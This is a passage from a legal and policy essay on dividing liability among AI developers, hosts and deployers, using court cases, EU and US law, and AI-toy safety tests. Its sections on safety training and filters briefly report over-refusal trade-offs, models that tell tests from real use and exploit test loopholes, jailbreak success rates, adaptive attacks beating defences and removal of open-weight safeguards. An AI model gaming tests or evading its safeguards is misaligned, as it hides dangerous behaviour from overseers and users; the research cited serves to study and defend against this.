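Chinese courts have had to adapt these ideas to image generators. The first two cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. On February 8, 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held an AI company liable because its service generated pictures substantially similar to the character when users asked for him. The company called another firm's model through an API, much as C does, and argued that it had outsourced the drawing.

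The court rejected that argument. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the court ordered the company to prevent further lookalikes with measures such as keyword filters, which is close to Volokh's remedy. The court also found the company at fault under rules that call for a complaints channel, warnings to users and labels on AI-generated images. The rights holder asked for RMB 300,000 and received RMB 10,000, about $1,400. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the defendant had not trained the model, and the firm that supplied it was not a party to the case.

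The second case concerned a platform that hosted user-made add-ons. Users of the Hangzhou platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that makes a general image model draw a particular subject reliably. Other users could then apply or download it. The operator, named in CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, said that users had supplied all the material and that it had a notice-and-takedown system.

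The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform on September 25, 2024, and a higher court upheld the ruling on December 30. The platform was found to have contributed to its users' infringement, though it had not infringed directly. It had to delete the infringing images and LoRAs and pay RMB 30,000, a tenth of what the claimant wanted. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the reasons the platform was refused the safe harbour: Ultraman was famous, the platform had recommended the add-ons on its homepage and earned money from members, a LoRA made the infringing result predictable, and the evidence did not clearly show a complaints channel in an obvious place.

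So the platform was liable for what it should have noticed, even if nobody had notified it. It began blocking Ultraman material only after it was sued, and the court took this as proof that the platform could have acted sooner, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. But the appeal court counted the same measures as evidence of a constructive attitude when it rejected a separate claim of unfair competition.

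A better-prepared platform won in Shanghai on November 3, 2025, in a case about a user who had trained and published a LoRA of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court ordered the user to pay RMB 50,000 but cleared the platform because it had complied with its takedown duties, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that the platform had a complaints mechanism and copyright clauses in its user terms. The court had not published its judgment, so it is hard to say how much the outcome depended on a quick removal and how much on Medusa being less famous than Ultraman.

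Reading the three cases together, Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) conclude in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that platforms need not screen in advance what users type or upload, but must take reasonable care, and more care if they profit. The top court has since issued guidelines, but according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), they don't decide whether training on copyrighted works is itself an infringement.

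### False statements in China and Germany

Chinese courts have also applied a test of reasonable care to false statements. A man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university campus and got a wrong answer. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot generated text defending the answer, promising RMB 100,000 if it was wrong and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for RMB 9,999. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claim in December 2025. The court held that product liability did not apply because generative AI is a service, and that the company had used standard safeguards and displayed clear warnings. Liang had also suffered no actual harm.

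Telling the chatbot it was wrong, as Liang did, does not notify the company, so a notice rule needs a channel that reaches someone who can act. The court would also expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and counselling, which might help the family in the fasting case.

A lawyer had more success against Baidu over an AI answer containing the false claim that he had gone to prison. The court found Baidu liable for defamation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). The same report describes an AI search platform that escaped liability for links to pirated television because it acted promptly and had not meant to infringe. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes a ruling, possibly in the same lawyer's case, that held a provider accountable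 but did not impose strict liability.

A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice is a precedent for the notice approach. A businessman had complained that Google's autocomplete linked his name with Scientology and fraud. The court held that Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance but had to act once it knew that one was unlawful.

The Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter view of Grok in September 2025. Grok's account on X had falsely said that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. In an interim order, the court forbade xAI to repeat the claim, reasoning that xAI had adopted it as its own by publishing it on Grok's account. On this view, xAI could be responsible even without an earlier complaint. The order still works like a very strong notice, because xAI now has to keep that specific statement out of all Grok's future answers. The case concerned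 a public post, and a private answer to one user might raise different questions.

That same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused to issue an order over one of Google's AI search summaries, after a doctors' association complained about how it described penis enlargement surgery. The judges thought the summary was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that a false one could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power.

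### Cox v. Sony

Notice counts for much less in American copyright law since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but in that period it closed only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

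The Supreme Court reversed the judgment on March 25, 2026. Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

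Sony objected that section 512 would then have no purpose, because Congress would have no reason to protect providers that close repeat infringers' accounts if providers that keep them open aren't liable anyway. Thomas replied that the section only creates defences and that, under its terms, a provider's failure to qualify must not count against it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because nobody had proved that it intended to help infringers. But she thought the majority had condemned the safe harbour to "obsolescence". She wrote that, under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another provider cut him off for piracy.

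In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following section 512 as extra protection. That would be sensible, because *Cox* concerns liability for someone else's infringement and leaves other claims open. If the homework helper reproduces a textbook chapter, the publisher can argue that the firm running the model made the copy itself.

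The Hangzhou platform would have a better chance in an American court. A host that ignored notices about Ultraman add-ons could argue that people also use its service for lawful pictures, and that knowing about infringement is not enough to make it liable. The rights holder would then need evidence such as the homepage recommendations to show that the host encouraged infringement. Unlike Cox, such a host can inspect the add-ons and delete one without cutting off anybody's internet connection, but liability under the majority's test depends on what the provider intended rather than how easily it could have acted.

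*Cox* does not change libel law, in which knowing that a statement is false can be part of the wrong. It also does not affect the Take It Down Act, which requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours, whatever the platform intended.

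## All the firms should answer to the victim and divide the bill

The family of the child who followed the fasting plan can show what the homework helper wrote and what she did next. They can't tell whether Firm A trained the model badly, Firm B's filter missed the plan or Firm C never passed on her age, because the firms hold the evidence. Each firm can also blame the other two. If the family had to prove each firm's part separately, they might lose all three cases even though at least one firm had failed.

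People who favour joint liability would let the family collect the whole loss from any responsible firm and leave the firms to settle their shares afterwards. The firms would still argue over who owed what, but they have the logs, contracts and engineers to work it out, and the family would already have its money. A would also have a reason to ask what C was building before selling to it, since A might end up paying C's share.

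Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a test that could help settle such an argument. If A keeps the original version of its model, engineers can put the child's question to both that version and the one C adapted. If only C's version produces the plan, C's changes are the likely cause. The engineers would have to repeat the question many times, because a model can answer it differently each time. The family could not run the test because it has neither version.

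### Dividing €900,000

Suppose the family's loss is €900,000, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to A, 10% to B and 40% to C, which is bankrupt.

| | Several liability | Joint liability, C's share spread in proportion | Joint liability, C's share left with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bears | €450,000 | €750,000 | €810,000 |
| B bears | €90,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| Family loses | €360,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

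In the middle column, A and B divide C's missing €360,000 in the same five-to-one ratio as their own shares, so A adds €300,000 and B adds €60,000. In the last column, the family has collected everything from A, and the law lets A recover only B's original share. The family could instead collect the full €900,000 from B, which would then have to pursue A for €750,000.

Joint liability does not by itself make a blameless firm pay. If A's model was sound and B's filter worked as B had promised, neither is responsible for the injury, and the family has only its claim against C, which is bankrupt. Much therefore depends on which firms the law treats as responsible.

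### The revised Product Liability Directive

EU law is about to widen that group. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that firms put on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text set the start date one day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected it. Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. If C launched the helper in 2025 and later gave it a new model with new dangers, the new rules could apply from the date of the change.

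The directive's strict liability covers software even when customers only reach it through the cloud. In the homework chain, the three firms would probably stand as follows:

- C is the manufacturer of the helper. It is liable for the helper's defects, including defects in components that it chose to build in.
- A is the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if its model was defective and made the helper defective, unless it proves that the helper's defect came from C's design or from instructions C gave it.
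- B probably supplies a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component if C controls its integration into the helper. Internet access does not count, and plain rented computing power is a harder case.

A is in a similar position to the American press maker whose machine was safe until someone else designed the production line. Under the directive, however, A has to prove that the fault lay in C's design.

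A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. If product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells the result would probably count as a manufacturer. A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change.

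If C fine-tunes A's model through A's own fine-tuning service, A has arguably authorised the change and remains liable alongside C. But A does not consent to a change merely by making it technically possible. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but it loses this defence for software and updates under its control. A developer that runs the model on its own servers therefore can't easily argue that the fault appeared later.

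Under the directive, firms liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, and national law determines what they can recover from each other. If A is in California, the family can also sue A's importer or authorised representative in the EU. No contract between the firms can reduce what the victim receives.

A small software supplier can, however, get the company that builds in its software to promise not to claim the money back. This helps a start-up that sells a model to a large manufacturer, but not a small C that buys from a large A, because C is then the company building in the software.

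### Proving the defect

The family must still prove that the helper was defective, that the child suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order a firm to disclose what it has, and even to compile new documents that a layperson can follow, with protection for trade secrets.
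2. If the firm fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
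4. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the family would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, it need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The firm can rebut any of these presumptions. The third and fourth stages matter most in an AI case, because even if the firm disclosed millions of lines of logs, the family might still be unable to explain why the model wrote what it did.

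A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how its users will foreseeably behave, and the European Parliament and Council specifically mention children. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a model card that disclosed the fasting problem would not protect A in Europe as it might under the American RISE Act.

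Firms have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It would be of little use to a firm whose AI gave teenagers dangerous diet advice, because testers can check for that with a few questions, but it might help with a failure that nobody had seen before. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

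### Advice, money and open-source models

C's best defence may be that the fasting plan was information. The directive covers software but not information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021. A reader had injured her foot by following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

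The family would answer that a program, not a columnist, generated the plan for a child who had given her age. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for harm when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The family's reading seems better, since the fault lies in how the program responds to children and not in one fixed text. But courts have not yet applied the new rules to a chatbot's advice.

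Many other victims in AI cases would get nothing under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so it would not help an airline passenger who overpaid for a ticket or a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool. The teacher falsely accused of theft could not claim for damage to his reputation alone. Only people can claim, so a company that loses customers over a false AI summary can't. All of these victims may still have claims under other laws.

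The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If C builds a volunteer's free model into the helper, C, not the volunteer, answers for the model's defects. Charging for the software or taking users' personal data for most purposes makes the supply commercial. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services. Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exclusion anyway, because their licences restrict what people can do with them.

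### Late countries

The directive only takes effect through national laws, and many EU countries are behind. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) still listed the same three in September.

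Germany has since joined them. Its parliament passed a law in October that applies from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will be late, because the bill that a parliamentary committee backed on November 19 has a proposed start date of January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

In a country that misses the deadline, the family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. It would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Some differences between countries may last longer. The directive largely forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient, but Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may let claimants use the fourth stage of proof more easily.

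### How the AI Act divides the work

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses four principles to explain how the Act divides duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A controls the training and can foresee general weaknesses, so it must document how it built and tested the model and pass information to firms that build on the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and A must also assess and reduce that risk.

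C's duties depend on what the helper is for. A tool that explains biology is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that grades pupils for a school is. For the grading tool, C would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The school would have to supervise the tool's use, keep the logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proved dangerous. The Act has no separate role for a host like B, but a company that supplies services for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give.

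The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay also affects lawsuits, because a victim can use the breach of a mandatory safety rule to trigger the directive's presumption of a defect only once the rule applies.

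A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies the underlying model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

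Few firms like C will come near that threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). If A trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens of homework dialogue takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

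But fine-tuning on that scale can undo a model's safety training. Hacker and Holweg would therefore combine a computing threshold with a structured review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They would also treat any firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act as a new manufacturer under the directive. Their test would catch dangerous changes that the Commission's threshold misses, but a small company would find it much harder to predict the effects of its changes than to calculate the computing power it used.

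### What Europe dropped

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who must prove fault. A court could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a firm had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool could have used this to sue over discrimination, which the product directive doesn't cover. The proposal would not have created a new right to damages or settled how firms divide them.

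The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Victims of these other harms must now rely on 27 different national systems, as Mozilla pointed out at the time. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving the law. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act regulates firms but does not give an injured person a claim for damages, so it can't replace the withdrawn law.

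Two studies from 2025 suggest different replacements. Beatriz Botero Arcila's plan for Mozilla would have firms share liability for proven fault, with room for stricter rules in some cases. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, argued in a study for the European Parliament that high-risk AI needs strict liability, with a single operator responsible to the victim. That operator would control the system and profit from it, and could seek reimbursement from other firms afterwards.

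If the helper counted as high-risk, Bertolini's plan would be simpler for the family. They would sue one firm, probably C, and would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Botero Arcila's plan requires them to prove that a firm was at fault, but it also lets them claim from A and B, which matters if C can't pay. A law could combine the two by having the family claim from one firm first and making the others liable if it fails to pay, but every firm would then have a reason to prepare for a lawsuit.

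### Colorado

Colorado legislators have fought over the same choice. The state's 2024 AI Act required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. At a special session in August 2025, legislators considered a replacement bill that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. Technology companies objected that they might have to pay for what their customers did. Negotiations failed, and legislators only postponed the 2024 act's effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

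In May 2026 Colorado replaced that act with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when a system has helped to decide about them and giving them ways to challenge the result. It appears to direct courts to divide liability between developer and deployer by relative fault, which is closer to what the companies wanted. Under such a rule, if a deployer went bankrupt, a person it had wrongly rejected would lose the deployer's share of the compensation.

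### When the richest firm pays

The main objection to joint liability everywhere is the one the companies raised in Colorado, that lawyers will look for the firm with the most money. In an AI chain, that is usually the developer or the cloud host. In the €900,000 case, A was responsible for half the harm but bears five-sixths of the loss. If A had a thousand customers like C, it could end up insuring all of them, and might charge every customer more or stop serving small ones. Evidence from American states that have cut back joint liability gives some idea of how firms respond.

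Supporters answer that somebody must bear C's €360,000. A and B both contributed to the injury, and A could have asked C for proof of insurance before selling to it. The child could not protect herself against C's bankruptcy. If C is solvent, A can recover C's share and bears only its own half. This argument is weaker for a firm that contributed very little to the harm. If A and C both went bankrupt, B would owe the full €900,000 even though it was only a tenth responsible.

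The shares may also be hard to justify. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* lists how to divide responsibility as one of four gaps in current law. It proposes to grade each firm by how specific its decisions were and how far it could foresee the harm. C, which chose to serve teenagers, would then owe more for a missing age check than A, which trained a model for everyone. But on the same facts, one judge could assign C 40% of the bill and another 70%.

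A cap would make the rule less unfair to minor contributors. If no firm had to pay more than twice its own share, B would owe at most €180,000. B would still pay €150,000 if only C was bankrupt, but if A went bankrupt too, the family would lose €720,000. EU countries can't adopt such a cap for claims under the new directive, because it forbids any national limit on what a liable firm owes the victim. They can still decide how the firms divide the bill, and A's contract with C can limit what either must pay back to the other.

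## Which firm can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A court that assigns Firm C 40% of the bill for the fasting plan needs a reason for the figure. One possible reason is that C could have prevented the injury for less money than A or B. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, built a theory of accident law on this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the sum of the harm that accidents do and the money people spend on avoiding them. It should therefore place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the damages the party would otherwise owe.

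In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier for courts. A judge only has to decide which party was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the answer, not work out the right precaution. This is difficult in an AI supply chain because the two abilities often belong to different firms. For example, C knows that its users are teenagers, but A controls the weights. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that the law can coherently hold a firm accountable only if the firm has knowledge and control at the same time.

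### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the homework helper's diet advice would cause harm worth 100 a year if nobody acted. A could retrain its model for 30, B could add a filter for 10, and C could check users' ages for 20. Each measure halves whatever harm remains.

| Measures taken | Harm left | Total cost if the helper bears all the training cost | Total cost if ten applications share it |
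|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training | 50 | 80 | 53 |
| Filter | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Age check | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Training and filter | 25 | 65 | 38 |
| Training and age check | 25 | 75 | 48 |
| Filter and age check | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| All three | 12.5 | 72.5 | 45.5 |

If the helper is the only product that benefits from the training, the filter is the best single measure, and B looks like the least-cost avoider. But adding an age check by C lowers the total further, from 60 to 55, because it prevents another 25 of harm at a cost of 20. Retraining the model instead would prevent the same 25 but cost 30, so it isn't worth adding.

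If ten applications share the cost of training, each pays 3, and training plus the filter becomes the best choice at 38. The age check is no longer worthwhile, since it would cost 20 to prevent 12.5 in harm. With only two applications, each pays 15 for training, and training plus the filter costs 50, still less than 55. Sharing the cost only makes sense if the other applications have the same problem. If they read invoices and never talk to a child, retraining the model doesn't help them, and the helper should bear the whole 30.

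The measures may also overlap. If the filter and the age check both stop the same half of the harmful answers, using both leaves 50 of harm and costs 30, for a total of 80. The filter alone would be better. Or the measures may work only together, in which case there is no single least-cost avoider. For example, B might have a strict filter for teenagers that it can switch on only if C passes on the user's age. Even when one firm is the least-cost avoider, making it solely liable may lead the others to do less to prevent harm.

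Calabresi suggested that when courts can't tell who the cheapest avoider is, they should put the cost on the party that can most easily pay or persuade the others to act. In the homework chain that is probably A or B, since either could make age checks a condition of service for thousands of customers at once. C can't get A to retrain a model, though it can buy a different one.

### What safety training achieves

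Measurements show that halving the harm is a reasonable guess for some kinds of training. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. OpenAI tested the old and new versions on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the old one, so unwanted answers fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about three-fifths.

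OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who judged answers in related tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a failure is open to dispute. Still, OpenAI did the work once, and every product that adopted the new version could benefit.

A second drawback of training is that the model also refuses some harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, tested 32 models on dangerous requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. Models that refused more of the dangerous requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Some developers did better than others on both counts, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But A can't assume that a model that never gives diet plans to children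 will still answer a dietitian.

Tests before release may also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed until customers have the product.

### What filters achieve

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of filters on the questions sent to a Claude model and the answers it gave. Anthropic used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to extract forbidden information, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and, in a sample of real conversations, increased the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

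Those costs fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first check that screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of a filter that examines every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. Paid testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a host that receives a million requests a month would refuse 500 of them. Whether that is too many depends on how many harmful answers the filter stops. If ten of the million requests would have led to serious harm and the filter stops nine, it has refused about 55 harmless requests for each harmful one. Most people would accept that to protect a child from starvation, but perhaps not to prevent mild rudeness.

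A diet filter would probably block more harmless requests than a weapons filter, because many pupils ask about calories, religious fasting or how the body burns fat, while few ask about nerve gas. The filter would have to distinguish those questions from the child's request using only the conversation, unless C supplied her age.

Defences often fail against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters and special training, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their inventors had usually reported failure rates near zero. A filter that a skilled attacker can beat might still have protected the child who asked about her swimming meet, because she wasn't trying to get around it, but it is less likely to stop a pupil who wants a nude picture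 of a classmate and has a reason to keep trying.

### What only the deployer can do

Toys with built-in chatbots offer a rough comparison of deployers. For PIRG's toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested a rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), a small robot called Miko 3 and FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and, where the toy allowed it, in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

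All three toys ran on commercial language models, but they behaved differently. With the user's age set to 5, the rocket refused most questions about dangerous objects, though it did suggest looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma, which had no age setting, also gave locations for knives and pills. The rocket's maker lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and Kumma used an OpenAI model by default, so the toy makers' own safeguards may explain part of the difference between the two. However, the makers of the rocket and Miko don't disclose exactly which models they use, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

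In its usual mode, the toy Miko kept no information from one question to the next, so nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. Murray and colleagues point out that this may also make the toy less engaging. A limit like this requires almost no computing, but the deployer may lose customers as a result.

Limits on subject are cheap for C too. A homework helper that refuses all questions about dieting is still a good homework helper.

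An age check helps only if the rest of the product uses the result. Daily Voice reports that PIRG's 2026 tests included a robotic pet that took new photos even in "Minor Mode", which was supposed to prevent that. A coalition of child safety groups also found Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Another listing offered the same age group a plush bunny that could link to ChatGPT, even though the seller knew the intended age and OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13.

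The cost of the third measure, human review, depends on how selectively C can use it. Suppose the helper answers 100,000 questions a month and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Checking every answer would take more than 3,300 hours a month, or about 21 full-time employees. If 1% of questions mention food or weight, checking only those would take 33 hours. The pupils who asked them would have to wait for a reply, but a delay is more tolerable for a question about weight loss than for one about photosynthesis.

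Deployers are still not reliable. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews children's media, found that 27% of the AI toy outputs it tested were unsuitable for children, even though every toy had safeguards.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

The case of Kumma, a toy bear, shows what a developer can do about a careless deployer. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold the bear for $99. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though customers could choose another model on a website. In the homework chain, FoloToy would be C, and OpenAI would be both A and B.

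In short conversations, Kumma tended to give a little information about an adult topic and then change the subject. In longer ones, it discussed sex explicitly and introduced sexual topics that the researchers had not raised. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". When the bear ran on a model from the French company Mistral instead, it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match. Neither model was safe enough for the toy without better protection from FoloToy. The researchers sometimes pressed hard, and the toys gave different answers to the same question, so the tests show what Kumma could say but not how often a child would hear it.

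OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot. When PIRG asked why toy makers could build on its models, OpenAI referred to its usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe". It also said it offered customers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use the tools.

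PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Suspending one account was quick and presumably cheap for OpenAI, but it acted only after outsiders had bought the bear and talked to it, even though it ran the model and says it monitors use.

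FoloToy spent a week on what it called "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", and the bear was on sale again by November 28 (Malay Mail, 2025). It is unclear which AI system the bear used after that. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy's website offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP found that the site named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

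In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still banned. Landymore lists three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI did not clarify which was true. In the first case, the ban worked, but FoloToy could still use OpenAI's name in its marketing. In the second, OpenAI could ban the company again if it noticed the new account. In the third, OpenAI had no access to cut off.

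By December 2025 PIRG reported that the Kumma bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, and in November 2026 it cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. FoloToy credits its own stronger moderation and safety rules. Landymore suspects that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 accounts for most of the improvement. If so, the developer's training made the bear safer, and the deployer contributed by choosing a better model. The suspension, the bad publicity and the lost sales came in the same few days, so nobody can tell which of them made FoloToy act.

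Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, also promised a thorough review after PIRG's 2025 tests. A year later, the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and directions to bleach and knives, Daily Voice reports. To prevent such failures, a developer may have to test every customer's product itself, which would be expensive, or at least add an inexpensive question at sign-up asking whether the product is for children.

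Shops can intervene without changing the software. In November 2026, NBC News found that a plush cat called Pixie-Paw, advertised for children as young as three, described massacres and gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores after NBC contacted them, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Amazon, which had sold NBC the toy, did not reply and was still offering it. A shop can stop new sales within days, but it can't fix the toy's answers, and families who already own one still have it.

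### Open-weight models

OpenAI could at least close FoloToy's account. Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no account to close, and those users can remove the model's safeguards.

In the invented example, if C runs the model on its own machines, it loses B's filter and has none unless it installs one. Among the remaining choices, C's age check alone is cheapest at 70 if only the helper benefits from training. If ten applications share the training cost, training plus the age check is cheapest at 48. Both results assume that C keeps the safeguards. If C removes them, the 30 that A spends does not protect C's users, and only C can still protect them.

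A developer can make removing a model's safeguards less useful by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed documents that could help someone make biological weapons. Finding those documents used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation.

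The method suits knowledge that few legitimate users need, but it would be a poor way to prevent the fasting plan. A model trained on no text about fasting could not warn a pupil against it, and could probably still work out a near-total fast from ordinary facts about calories.

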